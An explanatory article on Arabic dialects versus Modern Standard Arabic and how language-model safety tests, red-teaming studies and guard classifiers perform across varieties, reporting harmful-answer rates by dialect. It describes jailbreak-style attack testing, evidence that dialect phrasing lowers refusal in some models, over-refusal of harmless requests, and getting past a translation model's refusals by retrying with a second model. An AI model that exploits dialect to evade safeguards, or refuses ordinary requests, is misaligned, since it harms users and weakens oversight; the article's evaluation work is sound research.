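# Arabic Dialects, Modern Standard Arabic and the Safety Behavior of Language Models

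## What are the Arabic dialects, and what counts as safe behavior in a language model?

Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal variety of Arabic, taught in schools and used in newspapers, courts and most books. It is nobody's first language. More than 400 million people grow up speaking a regional dialect instead, and since social media arrived they have written a great deal in dialect too. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receive both kinds of Arabic. Their developers train them to decline harmful requests, and online platforms run classifiers that flag abusive text. Whether these protections work as well in dialect as in MSA depends partly on how much the two differ and partly on how the protections are judged.

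### Diglossia

Diglossia is the use of a formal and an everyday variety of a language side by side. Charles Ferguson took the word from French and defined it in *Diglossia* (1959) from the cases of Arabic, Modern Greek, Swiss German and Haitian Creole. In each, people learn a "low" variety at home and use it for conversation, then learn a "high" variety at school and use it for most writing and formal speech. The division is so strict that people read a newspaper aloud in the high variety but discuss the story in the low one, and a shopper who haggled in the high variety would invite ridicule. Educated Arabs often told Ferguson's contemporaries that they never used the low variety, although they used it all day.

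Many common ideas have one word in formal Arabic and another in the dialects, and the choice between them marks a whole sentence as formal or everyday. Ferguson's examples, which use Cairo Arabic to represent the dialects, include formal *dhahaba* and everyday *rah* for "went", and *al-an* and *dilwa'ti* for "now". A newspaper quoting someone who used the everyday word for "saw" would print the formal one. English has pairs like "purchase" and "buy", but English speakers can use both words in writing and in speech.

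Ferguson assigned most writing to the high variety, but people now also write in the dialects, which still have no standard spelling, as Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025) point out in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*. In *SalamahBench*, a safety test for Arabic models, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) infer from diglossia that users will probably address a chatbot in their own dialect. The inference is reasonable, though it is not based on a count of real conversations.

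### The main groups

Researchers have no agreed list of dialects and divide them by five or six regions, more than 20 countries or over 100 cities, depending on the purpose. Four broad groups are enough for most of the safety literature: Egyptian; Levantine (Syria, Lebanon, Jordan, Palestine); Gulf, which in many datasets also includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq; and Maghrebi (Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya, Mauritania). Egyptian is widely understood elsewhere because of film and television. Maghrebi is the hardest for other Arabs to understand.

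Vocabulary is where the distance from MSA is easiest to see. Shaban and Habash (2025), in *The Arabic Generality Score*, cite a measurement that puts the word-level difference between MSA and the dialects at 37% to 67%. The difference falls unevenly across topics. Industry Arabic, a translation company, notes that "United Nations" is much the same everywhere while "I want to eat something now" changes from dialect to dialect. A school maths problem about an egg farm shows how quickly homely words diverge. Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, hired professional translators to put 250 such problems into MSA and five dialects. The farmer's hens are *dajajat* in MSA and *firakh* in Egyptian, and the Moroccan version has *ferma* for "farm" and *simana* for "week", both from French. (Eleven language models averaged 70% on the translated MSA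 problems and 55% on the Moroccan ones.)

Grammar differs as well. MSA nouns have endings that mark three cases, while dialect nouns have no cases. *ALDi* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2023) gives pairs of MSA and Egyptian sentences that differ in a single feature. "She will say" is *sataqul* in MSA and *hat'ul* in Egyptian, with a different prefix for the future. "She is not saying" is two words in MSA, *la taqul*, but one in Egyptian, *mabit'ulsh*, where the negation surrounds the verb. A keyword search for the standard negative *la* therefore misses the Egyptian form.

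### "I want to go now"

A harmless sentence of a few words is enough to show the problem for a reader who knows only MSA.

| Variety | Arabic script | Romanized | What a reader of MSA alone would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | أريد أن أذهب الآن | urid an adhhab al-an | Nothing |
| Egyptian | عايز أروح دلوقتي | ayiz aruh dilwa'ti | *ayiz* ("wanting"), and probably *dilwa'ti* ("now"), though the word for "time" is visible inside it |
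| Levantine | بدي روح هلق | biddi ruh halla' | *biddi* ("I want") and *halla'* ("now") |
| Gulf | أبغى أروح الحين | abgha aruh al-hin | Perhaps *abgha* ("I want"), which resembles a formal verb for "seek"; *al-hin* looks like "the time" |
| Moroccan | بغيت نمشي دابا | bghit nemshi daba | *daba* ("now") entirely; the other two words mislead |

None of the words in the MSA sentence appear in the other four. The dialects don't use the linking word *an* because they put the second verb directly after "want". Haspelmath's *'Want' Complement Subjects* gives an Egyptian example with the same structure, "I want to talk to the manager". The verb *aruh* is the easiest of the dialect words, since MSA has a related verb meaning "go away".

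Moroccan is the awkward case because some of its verbs look like MSA verbs with different meanings. *Nemshi* means "I go", because Maghrebi verbs mark "I" with an initial *n-*, but the same letters spell "we walk" in MSA. *Bghit* has the form of a past tense, so it looks like "I sought". A reader relying on MSA could misunderstand these verbs without noticing, which is arguably worse than not understanding them at all.

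The sentence also varies within each group. *Side-by-side comparisons*, an unsigned guide for learners, gives *tawwa* for "now" in Tunisia and *daba* further west, and lists *hassa* as a Palestinian alternative to *halla'*. Wording varies even within one city, as in the parallel translations that Shaban and Habash used, where the Cairo versions of "wanted" include *ayiz*, *awiz* and a word closer to "in need of".

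### Why the boundary is blurred

The table separates varieties that people mix in practice, often within a sentence. Keleg and colleagues (2023) analyzed transcripts of Egyptian president El-Sisi and found three registers in one address to the press. He read the prepared text in MSA, answered a question about gas prices in a mixture of MSA and Egyptian, and used more Egyptian to answer one about human rights. Labeling the whole address "MSA" or "Egyptian" would be wrong for part of it.

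Spelling also varies. The word for "heart" is *qalb* in MSA, but people in Beirut pronounce it *'alb*. A writer from Beirut can keep the MSA spelling (قلب) or write what they hear (ألب), and both are normal. Shaban and Habash report that a single dialect word may have more than 25 spellings. *Curras + Baladi* (2022), a collection of annotated Levantine text, notes that the same person may spell a word two ways in the same sentence. Researchers have devised a shared convention, CODA, that maps these variants onto one form. It makes spelling consistent within a dataset, but ordinary users don't write in it.

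The dialects also overlap far more than the usual labels suggest. In a 2025 study, Keleg and colleagues took 978 dialect tweets from 14 countries and had three people from each of 11 countries judge whether a speaker of their dialect could have written them. By majority judgment in each country, 56% of the tweets were valid in more than one region, and 12% were valid in all five regions the study used. *NADI 2024* (2024), a dialect-identification contest, includes a tweet from the United Arab Emirates that translates roughly as "Where does this one play? I haven't seen him." Annotators accepted it as Algerian, Palestinian and Yemeni.

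Most very short sentences are ambiguous, but so are many of 16 to 25 words. Across the 2025 dataset, the number of countries where a sentence was valid correlated more strongly with how dialectal the sentence was (-0.52) than with its length (-0.28).

That last quantity, the level of dialectness, is how far a sentence departs from MSA, on a scale from 0 (MSA) to 1 (strongly dialectal). The 2023 paper introduced it to replace the yes-or-no label, and opens with the example "the man cheered us". An Egyptian can change only the word for "man", by a single letter, or can also replace the verb, either with one that Egyptian and Levantine share or with a slangier one used in Egypt. Each version is further from MSA than the one before, but a conventional dialect label would treat all three alike.

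Keleg and colleagues scored how dialectal a sentence is using 127,835 reader comments and article sentences from Egyptian, Jordanian and Saudi newspapers. At least three people had rated each one as MSA, a little dialectal, mixed or mostly dialectal. These ratings count as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the sentence's score is their average, so ratings of 1/3, 1/3 and 1 give about 0.56. A model trained on the scores had a typical error of 0.18 on new sentences, against 0.49 for a system that could only answer 0 or 1. The model reacted to some features more than others, scoring a sentence with Egyptian negation above 0.9 but one with an Egyptian passive only 0.36.

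The measure has limits. Its training data contains very little Maghrebi, although the model still separated Tunisian and Moroccan Bible verses from their MSA counterparts. Speakers of different dialects sometimes rate the same sentence differently. Shaban and Habash object that a single scale cannot distinguish a local word from a widely shared one, such as *shwayy* ("a little"), which is not MSA but is used from North Africa to the Gulf. They propose a second score for how widely a word is used. Even the single scale is an improvement for safety testing, because a set of "Egyptian" prompts might be one letter away from MSA or full of Cairo slang, and a model that handles the first may not handle the second.

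So far this section has assumed Arabic script, but many people also write Arabizi, Arabic in Latin letters and digits, where 3 and 7 stand for two consonants that English lacks. The Egyptian sentence above might be written "3ayez aroo7 delwa2ty". Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, cite a corpus of Algerian comments with 69 Arabizi spellings of the phrase "God willing". They also surveyed 189 speakers in 2025. Ten of the Egyptians had stopped using Arabizi, compared with at most one respondent in each of the other four countries they analyzed. Some respondents in Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia preferred it to Arabic script. The researchers recruited largely through research mailing lists and social media, so the survey is weak evidence of how common Arabizi is overall. It does suggest that people still use Arabizi even though phones no longer make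 it necessary.

### What safe behavior means

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. This stage, called pretraining, does not reliably teach it to refuse requests. Safety training then teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers usually train the model first on examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Fanar, an Arabic model from Qatar, went through both steps. According to Abdelnasser and colleagues, the published accounts of Fanar and its Saudi counterpart, ALLaM, focus more on cultural and linguistic fit than on specific harms.

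A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request as if it were harmful. For example, an Egyptian who writes *hamut min il-gu'* ("I'm dying of hunger") and asks what's open nearby is looking for a restaurant, so a model that offers only a crisis line has over-refused. A model that refused everything would never help a criminal but would be useless, so over-refusal has to count as an error alongside harmful answers. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusal from safety, since an answer that doesn't refuse may or may not contain anything harmful.

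For that reason, the harmful response rate is more informative. It is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer, and some papers call it the attack success rate. In *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave 23 unsafe answers to 500 harmful dialect prompts, a rate of 4.6%. Another language model judged which answers were unsafe. When a person relabeled 242 of the answers, the two agreed 77.7% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Given that level of agreement, I would put little weight on differences of one or two percentage points between models. Comparing varieties also requires the same requests in each variety. Otherwise, a gap between MSA and Moroccan might only reflect harsher questions in one of the sets.

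A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a user's request or a model's answer as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 uses those two labels and also gives a category of harm. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", and also reports whether an answer was a refusal. Some guard models check a finished answer, while others check it word by word as the model produces it. Developers use guard models to block text in live products, and researchers use them to score other models.

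A safety evaluation needs separate evidence on how a model responds to harmful requests in dialect and on whether a classifier recognizes harmful text in dialect, such as a request to a chatbot or an insult on social media. *ArabicDialectSafety* tests both and reports them separately. The separation matters because poor comprehension can push the results in opposite directions. A chatbot that misreads a harmful Moroccan request may produce harmless nonsense and score as safe, while a classifier that misreads a Moroccan insult fails to flag it. Classifier errors can also distort the chatbot results when a guard model does the scoring. If the guard model misses harmful answers written in dialect, the chatbot's harmful response rate in dialect will look lower than it is.

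## Which kind of Arabic are safety tests written in?

Almost every published safety score for Arabic comes from tests written in MSA. The first large tests with labeled dialect prompts appeared only in 2026. Before then, an "Arabic" score gave little information about how a model would treat someone writing in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. Some scores count harmful answers, while others measure whether a model can recognize harm. Much of the grading is automatic, and the automatic judges make many mistakes in Arabic.

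### Arabic as a single language

The multilingual safety tests of 2023 have one Arabic version each. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced MultiJail, a small test. *BabelSafe* (2026), a later multilingual test, reports that MultiJail has 315 harmful English prompts, and 300 of these came from chatbot attacks collected by the AI company Anthropic. Human translators put the prompts into nine languages, including Arabic, which the researchers grouped with Korean and Thai as "medium-resource", meaning that a moderate amount of training text exists. The translators were told to keep the original meaning. That instruction leaves the choice of Arabic variety to the translator, who will normally choose MSA. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

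XSafety, from *All Languages Matter* (2023), has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, 200 for each of 14 safety issues. Thirteen of the issues came from a Chinese test and one from an English test. The team removed sentences tied to Chinese culture to make the set universal. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), which used the prompts for training, reports that they were machine-translated and then professionally proofread twice. In a random check of a tenth of the text, more than 99% passed. This is good evidence that the translations are accurate, but an accurate translation can still be worded in a way no Arabic speaker would type. Abdelnasser and colleagues, who reused the Arabic prompts in SalamahBench, describe them as entirely MSA.

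### Why translation tends to produce MSA

A translated test can end up in MSA without anyone deciding against dialect. A client who orders a translation into "Arabic" normally expects MSA, which has a standard spelling and is the variety that translators learn to write. Machine translation with a single setting for Arabic usually produces MSA too. Proofreading then makes dialect even less likely, because a dialect word looks like a mistake to someone checking grammar. Test prompts also tend to be complete, tidy questions that don't call for slang.

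Translators can write in dialect when asked. RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text in 28 languages, has 1,050 Arabic prompts from speakers of Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi Arabic. But according to Abdelnasser and colleagues, 1,000 of the prompts have no dialect label, so a researcher would have to label them before comparing varieties. Most of the prompts are also sentence fragments for a model to continue, rather than requests for it to respond to.

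A translated test keeps the original's choice of harms as well as its tidy style. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test built around the laws and institutions of particular countries, makes this criticism of translated English tests in general. One remedy is to localize the questions. Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, starting from the Chinese version of Do-Not-Answer, a collection of requests that a model should decline. A Chinese speaker translated the questions into English, and an Arabic speaker translated the English into Arabic. The team then replaced the local references, changing the name Wang Cong to Omar, the technology company Tencent to the dairy company Almarai, and a question about people in Shandong to one about Upper Egypt. They added 3,073 questions on sensitive regional topics, such as human rights and disputed history,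 to these 2,726 general ones. The questions come in three versions: a direct request, an indirect one, and a harmless one that contains sensitive words to test for over-refusal.

The localization changed the questions' content much more than their language. Ashraf and colleagues write that they considered the dialects of 22 countries when they collected the regional questions, but they also say the dataset may not fully capture dialect variation. The nine sample questions in the main text of their paper are all in MSA. A question about corruption in the Lebanese government is written in MSA rather than Lebanese Arabic, and even "Is my teammate Omar an idiot?" begins with *hal*, a formal question word that Egyptian and Levantine speakers leave out in conversation.

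They tested five models and had GPT-4o grade the answers. On the general questions, it marked as harmful 14.5% of its own answers, 17.7% of those from the Arabic model Jais, 23.1% from Qwen2, 32.5% from Llama 3 and 35.3% from AceGPT, another Arabic model. About a third of these questions are harmless, so the figures are not strictly harmful response rates. For controversial regional topics, they graded each answer twice, from the viewpoint of a government and from that of its opposition. The viewpoint made a large difference. Across the regional questions, 77.5% of Llama 3's answers were graded harmful from the government's viewpoint and 53.1% from the opposition's.

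Ashraf and colleagues conclude that models are much more vulnerable in Arabic, where 25% to 56% of answers were harmful, compared with under 4% in English and Chinese. The Arabic range includes the regional questions, where the definition of harm depends on which side the grader takes, so it is weak evidence about Arabic as a language. It also provides no separate evidence about the dialects.

### Recognizing harm and refusing to help

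*AraTrust* (2025) consists of 522 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, privacy, illegal activities and mental health. *AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025) classifies the whole set as MSA and reports that many of the questions came from college exams. GPT-4 scored highest on *AraTrust*, while AceGPT 7B and Jais 13B struggled to reach 60%.

A good exam result is limited evidence of safety, because a model could recall every rule in the exam and still comply with a request that breaks one. Suppose a question asks what an employee should do with a colleague's medical file, and one option is to keep it confidential. A model can pick that option by recalling the rule. A user who wants the file doesn't give the model a list of options, so the model has to recognize what the user is after and decline, even though it was also trained to be helpful.

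AraSafe also tests recognition, but its prompts are much closer to real use. Mubarak and colleagues recruited 110 Arabic speakers, who typed more than 120,000 prompts to chatbots over three months. Two experts labeled a random 12,141 of these as safe or as one of eight kinds of harm. The main experiment gave models the same labeling task and scored them by macro-F1, which gives the rare harmful prompts as much weight as the safe ones. GPT-4o scored 89.0%, Qwen3-8B 81.7% and Fanar 78.9%. Jais-13B scored 35.3%, below the 47.3% a model would get by labeling every prompt safe. Some of the models also didn't follow the instruction to give only a label. In one case Jais responded with an apology and a refusal to help, which the researchers had to convert into a label by hand.

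A model's score at recognizing harmful prompts may not predict how safely it answers them. In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026) had experts write 801 attack prompts in MSA and grade the answers of seven models on a four-point scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the safest, with 68% safe answers, followed by a preview of ALLaM with 58% and GPT-4o with 54%. The order of ALLaM and GPT-4o was reversed on AraSafe, where an ALLaM preview of the same size scored 47.1% at recognizing harmful prompts, far behind GPT-4o. The two tests use different prompts, so this isn't a clean comparison. The ASAS experts also recorded the most effective prompt they found for each scenario, so the ASAS scores are closer to a worst case than to a rate for ordinary requests.

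Other researchers have since used AraSafe to study refusal directly. *Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery* takes 12,077 prompts from AraSafe and measures how often five models refuse the unsafe ones and the harmless ones.

### What people typed when they had a choice

Mubarak and colleagues told their participants to use MSA, their own dialect and, where it suited, English. An automatic dialect identifier classified 84% of the prompts as MSA, and in a manual check of 500 prompts, about 90% were MSA. This is limited evidence against the expectation of Abdelnasser and colleagues that people will address a chatbot in dialect. All 110 participants had a university degree, and they were doing paid work from a list of categories with example prompts, which may well have encouraged them to write in formal Arabic.

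The dialect labels are also doubtful. Eighty-two participants came from Egypt or Sudan, but the identifier assigned only 305 prompts to the Nile Valley. It assigned 582 to the Gulf, though only two participants came from the Arabian Peninsula, one from Saudi Arabia and one from Yemen. At the average rate, two people would have contributed about 220 prompts across all varieties of Arabic. Many of the "Gulf" prompts are therefore probably in another variety, an unsurprising error since many sentences are valid in several dialects.

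Even with better labels, AraSafe would have too few harmful prompts to serve as a dialect test. Perhaps 125 to 200 of its 1,258 harmful prompts are in any dialect, if dialect is as common among them as in the whole set.

### Tests with dialect prompts

*ArabicDialectSafety* contains 24,051 prompts that native speakers wrote from scratch over six weeks. Of these, 48% are in MSA and the rest are in Syrian, Moroccan, Egyptian, Palestinian or Algerian dialect, with none from the Gulf. The dialect prompts are probably the most natural in any of the safety tests. But each research team wrote its own requests, so the varieties differ in subject as well as in language. For instance, more than half of the Egyptian prompts involve sexual content, while none of the Moroccan ones do. Among the seven models tested on harmful dialect prompts, the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% to 4.6%, with GPT-4o-mini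 the highest.

SalamahBench has the opposite strengths. Its 8,270 harmful requests are matched prompts, meaning that each exists in MSA and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. Abdelnasser and colleagues pooled nine earlier collections, including XSafety, AraSafe and the Arabic Do-Not-Answer questions, and added 100 prompts about defamation. They converted everything to MSA, even prompts that Arabic speakers had written in dialect, and people checked that each request was harmful. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then translated the requests into the five dialects and revised its drafts. A request first written in Egyptian could therefore have been machine-translated twice before it entered the Egyptian test set.

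The translation model at first refused 157 of the requests. Dropping them would have made the test milder in the areas that matter most, so the team retried them and then used a second model, which left two unresolved. In a native speaker audit, 120 Egyptian translations scored 4.99 out of 5 for meaning and 4.98 for keeping the harmful intent. The lowest score, 4.59, was for authenticity, meaning whether the text was really Egyptian or mostly MSA with a few words changed. The other four dialects have had only an automatic check, in which one Gemini model scored another's translations. Moroccan is the main worry because it is the furthest from MSA. The team also reports no scores for level of dialectness, so the prompts could be closer to MSA than what people write.

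On the MSA prompts, the average rate of unsafe or "controversial" answers across 11 kinds of harm was 7.4% for ALLaM 2, 11.4% for Fanar 2 and 21.5% for a third Arabic model, Karnak 1. The next section uses these rates as baselines for the dialect comparison.

| Test | Prompts | Kinds of harm | Origin | Variety | The model's task | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AraTrust* | 522 | 8 | People, partly from exams | MSA | Choose an option | Answer key |
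| Ashraf and colleagues | 5,799 | 18 | Chinese via English, plus new questions | MSA in the samples, no labels | Answer | GPT-4o |
| Mubarak and colleagues | 12,141 | 8 | 110 Arabic speakers | 84% to 90% MSA | Label the prompt | Human labels |
| Abed and colleagues | 801 | 8 | Human experts | MSA | Answer | Human experts |
| *ArabicDialectSafety* | 24,051 | 7 | Native speakers | 48% MSA, five dialects | Label the prompt, and answer 500 | Human labels, GPT-5.2 for the answers |
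| Abdelnasser and colleagues | 8,270 in six varieties | 11 and "other" | Earlier tests, machine translation | MSA and five dialects | Answer | Guard models |

### How reliable are the automatic judges?

Several of these results rely on a model to judge which answers are harmful. Ashraf and colleagues had a native speaker label a sample of 300 Arabic items and compared the labels with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o matched the speaker on 91% of the items, but it caught only 74.2% of the harmful answers, and only 54.8% of the answers it flagged were harmful. These percentages correspond to 31 harmful answers and 42 flagged by GPT-4o, 23 of them correctly and 19 wrongly. If GPT-4o overcounted at the same rate on all the general questions, the published counts would be about a third too high.

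*Jais 2* (2026), which describes a newer version of Jais, reaches a similar view. Its developers ran the test on their own models, checked a random sample of outputs by hand, and found many false positives, which they concluded had affected the reported gap between Arabic and English. They then reworded one of the judge's grading questions. The change seems justified, though developers who relax the grading of their own model have an interest in the outcome.

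Abed and colleagues found the reverse problem with the same judge, GPT-4o. On their attack prompts, it agreed with the human graders only about half the time and caught about 22% of the unsafe answers. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since Ashraf and colleagues gave GPT-4o specific questions to answer about each type of risk. The mix of answers also differed, with about one in ten harmful in Ashraf and colleagues' study and around half in Abed and colleagues'. No single correction for GPT-4o's errors in judging Arabic would work across studies.

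Guard models vary even more. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two people label 1,440 answers, with a third settling disagreements, and 610 were labeled unsafe. Qwen3Guard caught 89.0% of these when its "controversial" label was counted as unsafe. Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4%, and PolyGuard, another multilingual guard model, caught 6.7%. PolyGuard's overall accuracy was 59.0%, while labeling every answer safe would have scored 57.6%. A majority vote among the three did not help much, because two weak guard models can outvote a good one. The choice of guard model can also change how safe a language model appears. On the same MSA prompts, Qwen3Guard labeled 24.3% of Jais 2's answers unsafe, while PolyGuard labeled 8.8% unsafe.

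These results do not show how well the judges handle dialect, because the models replied in MSA 98.5% of the time, even though five-sixths of the prompts were in dialect. Only 22 of the 1,440 answers were in any dialect, so Qwen3Guard's accuracy of 84.7% is in effect a figure for MSA. For these models, the rarity of dialect answers removes most of the concern that a guard model might miss harmful content because it is in dialect. The concern remains for any model that replies in the user's own variety, and Abdelnasser and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how well guard models judge such answers. The human check in *ArabicDialectSafety* does not answer this question, because it covered answers to dialect prompts, and those answers may have been in MSA.

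Some judges, such as the Arabic guard model FanarGuard, take both the user's prompt and the answer as input, so they need to handle dialect prompts even when the answer is in MSA. In a separate check on 120 of the labeled answers, FanarGuard caught 7 of the 24 unsafe ones, but this sample is far too small to tell whether dialect prompts made answers harder for it to classify.

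## Do models refuse harmful requests less often in dialect?

Some models do, and the difference in harmful answers is usually a few percentage points. At least one model is about as safe in dialect as in MSA, or safer. The evidence is thin because only two studies, both from 2026, appear to have put the same harmful requests to models in MSA and in a named dialect. Abdelnasser and colleagues counted harmful answers from four models in five dialects, while *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* counted refusals by five models in Egyptian and Levantine. Both relied on machine translation and tested downloadable models with 3 to 41 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the large commercial chatbots.

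Multilingual studies usually treat Arabic as one language, so they don't show whether models refuse harmful requests less often in dialect. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) has separate results for Belarusian, Bosnian and Bulgarian but a single row for Arabic, where the rate of successful attacks ranges from 0.1% to 13.9% across eight models.

*ArabicDialectSafety* covers commercial models, but it has no MSA baseline and doesn't report results for each dialect separately. Its figures still put a rough limit on the gap between dialect and MSA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 3 unsafe answers to 500 harmful dialect prompts, so even if it had given none in MSA, the difference would be only 0.6 percentage points. The true limit is somewhat higher because the automatic judge tended to miss unsafe answers. These rates also don't carry over to other tests. Fanar 2 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the prompts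 here, but it averages about 13% in dialect in Abdelnasser and colleagues' study, which used different requests and a stricter judge.

### How a matched comparison works

With matched prompts, each request serves as its own control. Suppose a researcher writes 200 harmful requests in MSA, has them translated into a dialect, and puts both versions to a model. These numbers are invented:

| | Harmful answer in MSA | No harmful answer in MSA |
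|---|---|---|
| **Harmful answer in dialect** | 6 | 18 |
| **No harmful answer in dialect** | 6 | 170 |

The harmful response rate is 12% in dialect (24 of 200) and 6% in MSA (12 of 200). The difference comes from 24 requests that had different outcomes in the two varieties, of which 18 got a harmful response only in dialect and 6 only in MSA. The other 176 had the same outcome in both, so they don't show which variety is riskier.

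If the variety made no difference, each of those 24 requests would have been equally likely to go wrong in either one, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen about 2% of the time (exact McNemar test, p = 0.02). If the two rates had been the same but no request had gone wrong in both varieties, the split would have been 24 to 12 and p would have been about 0.07. A study that publishes only the two rates therefore doesn't give readers enough information to run this test.

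Poor translation could produce the same gap even if dialect itself has no effect. Suppose that 12 of the MSA requests ask how a certain crime happens, and the translator turned them into requests for instructions. The model gives a harmless explanation in MSA and harmful instructions in dialect, so all 12 are counted in the "only in dialect" cell. Without them the split is 6 to 6, so the mistranslated requests account for the whole gap.

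Translation errors can also hide a gap. A translator who softens a request, or picks a dialect word that the model takes in an innocent sense, makes the model look safer in dialect. The best protection is to have people who speak both varieties check that the two versions of each request ask for the same thing equally plainly.

### Harmful answers in five dialects

Abdelnasser and colleagues gave each model all 8,270 of their requests in six varieties, for 49,620 answers per model, using settings that remove most of the randomness from the answers. They graded the answers with Qwen3Guard and counted any labeled "controversial" as harmful. The table shows the rate of flagged answers averaged across 11 categories of harm, so a category with 106 requests counts as much as one with 1,046.

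| Variety | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 7.4% | 11.4% | 21.5% |
| Egyptian | 5.8% | 12.9% | 24.8% |
| Lebanese | 6.4% | 13.6% | 26.6% |
| Syrian | 6.6% | 12.7% | 25.7% |
| Saudi | 6.2% | 12.9% | 24.1% |
| Moroccan | 8.3% | 12.5% | 25.9% |

Karnak's rate of flagged answers was 3.9 points higher on average in the five dialects than in MSA, with a 95% interval of about 2.7 to 5.1. Fanar's was 1.5 points higher (0.4 to 2.6). ALLaM's was 0.8 points lower, but the interval includes zero. The differences between models are much larger than those between varieties. Even in MSA, Karnak is about three times as likely as ALLaM to give a flagged answer.

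The fourth model was Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model from Alibaba. Its average rate was 1.3% in MSA and 3.4% to 5.9% in the dialects, the largest relative increase in the study, though from a very low starting point. Across the four models and five dialects, the rate was clearly higher in dialect than in MSA in 12 of 20 comparisons and clearly lower in 2 (ALLaM in Egyptian and Saudi). The direction was unclear in the other 6.

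Much of the increase comes from one category of harm, intellectual property, which has 166 requests for things such as the text of copyrighted books. Qwen 3.8's rate for these requests rose from 3.0% in MSA to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects. Because the average weights all 11 categories equally, this category accounts for about two points of Qwen's average increase, roughly half or more of the total. Intellectual property doesn't explain the whole increase. When each of the 8,270 requests counts equally, Qwen's rate still rose from 1.4% to between 2.5% and 3.6%, and the intellectual property requests could account for at most 0.6 points of that.

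For requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons, dialect shifted the rates for ALLaM and Karnak in opposite directions. ALLaM's rate fell from 19.5% in MSA to 7.4% in Egyptian, while Karnak's rose from 42.9% in MSA to 50.6% in Egyptian and 59.3% in Lebanese. With 231 of these requests, ALLaM's fall in Egyptian and Karnak's rise in Lebanese are both unlikely to be due to chance. No general rule about whether dialect weakens safety would hold for both models.

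### Counting requests instead of averaging categories

Abdelnasser and colleagues also published the number of requests in each category that drew a flagged answer in only one of the two varieties. The totals over the 11 categories, which contain 4,767 requests, can be compared in the same way as the numbers in the invented example. In each cell, the left-hand number counts requests with answers flagged only in dialect, and the right-hand number counts those with answers flagged only in MSA.

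| Dialect | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 121 / 202 | 208 / 165 | 361 / 265 |
| Lebanese | 117 / 191 | 213 / 169 | 483 / 288 |
| Syrian | 120 / 189 | 207 / 153 | 452 / 298 |
| Saudi | 103 / 193 | 173 / 161 | 349 / 307 |
| Moroccan | 182 / 186 | 254 / 191 | 510 / 293 |

ALLaM's overall change was indistinguishable from zero when averaged across categories, but counting individual requests showed it was clearly safer in four of the five dialects and the same in Moroccan. The two methods disagree mainly because ALLaM got worse on intellectual property, a small category that has a large influence on the average.

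Fanar in Saudi Arabic shows the reverse. Its average rose by 1.5 points, a statistically significant increase by the study's test, but the counts of flagged answers are nearly even, at 173 to 161. Intellectual property alone added more than a point to the average, while Fanar gave fewer flagged answers to hate speech requests, a much larger category. Neither method is the correct one, because each depends on how the categories are weighted. Weighting each kind of harm equally is reasonable but exaggerates small categories. The counts depend on the mix of requests, which reflects the older tests the team happened to pool rather than what people ask chatbots. Karnak is worse in dialect by both methods, although the difference in counts for Saudi is small enough to be due to chance.

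With Karnak, 803 of the 4,767 requests had a different result in Moroccan than in MSA, but the net increase was only 217 because results changed in both directions. Some of these changes would probably occur with any rewording. The study doesn't include a second MSA version of each request, which would have shown how many.

### Could translation or grading explain the gap?

Egyptian is the only dialect in which native speakers have checked the translations, so the Egyptian results deserve the most weight. Karnak and Qwen 3.8 were less safe in Egyptian than in MSA, while ALLaM was safer. Fanar was less safe by 1.5 points, but the difference was not quite significant after correcting for the number of tests.

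Given the Egyptian audit, translation errors are unlikely to explain Karnak's net increase of 96 harmful answers in Egyptian, or 2.0% of all requests. The 120 audited translations averaged 4.98 out of 5 for keeping the harmful intent, so at most 3 of them (2.5%) lost any marks. Nearly all such errors would have to make harmful answers more likely to produce the gap, and softening a request should normally make them less likely. The sample is small, so the real error rate could be a few points higher.

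No such argument can be made for Moroccan, which had the highest rate for Qwen 3.8 and, for Karnak, the largest net increase in requests. Nobody has published a human check of the Moroccan translations, though the team says native speakers are checking the other four dialects.

Grading is less of a concern for the three Arabic models because they answered almost entirely in MSA, so the judge graded the same variety on both sides of each comparison. The judge made many mistakes, but there is no obvious reason it would make more of them after an Egyptian request than after an MSA one.

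For Qwen 3.8 this is uncertain, because people labeled none of its answers. The guard models' results also conflict. Llama Guard 4 flagged 3.0% of Qwen's answers to Moroccan requests, compared with 0.3% in MSA and 0.8% to 0.9% in the other dialects. PolyGuard flagged fewer in Moroccan (0.5%) than in MSA (1.0%), though it misses so much harmful text that its figures mean little. Perhaps Qwen 3.8 replies in Moroccan more often than the Arabic models do, and the guard models handle those replies differently, but someone would have to read the answers to find out.

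### Refusals and missed requests

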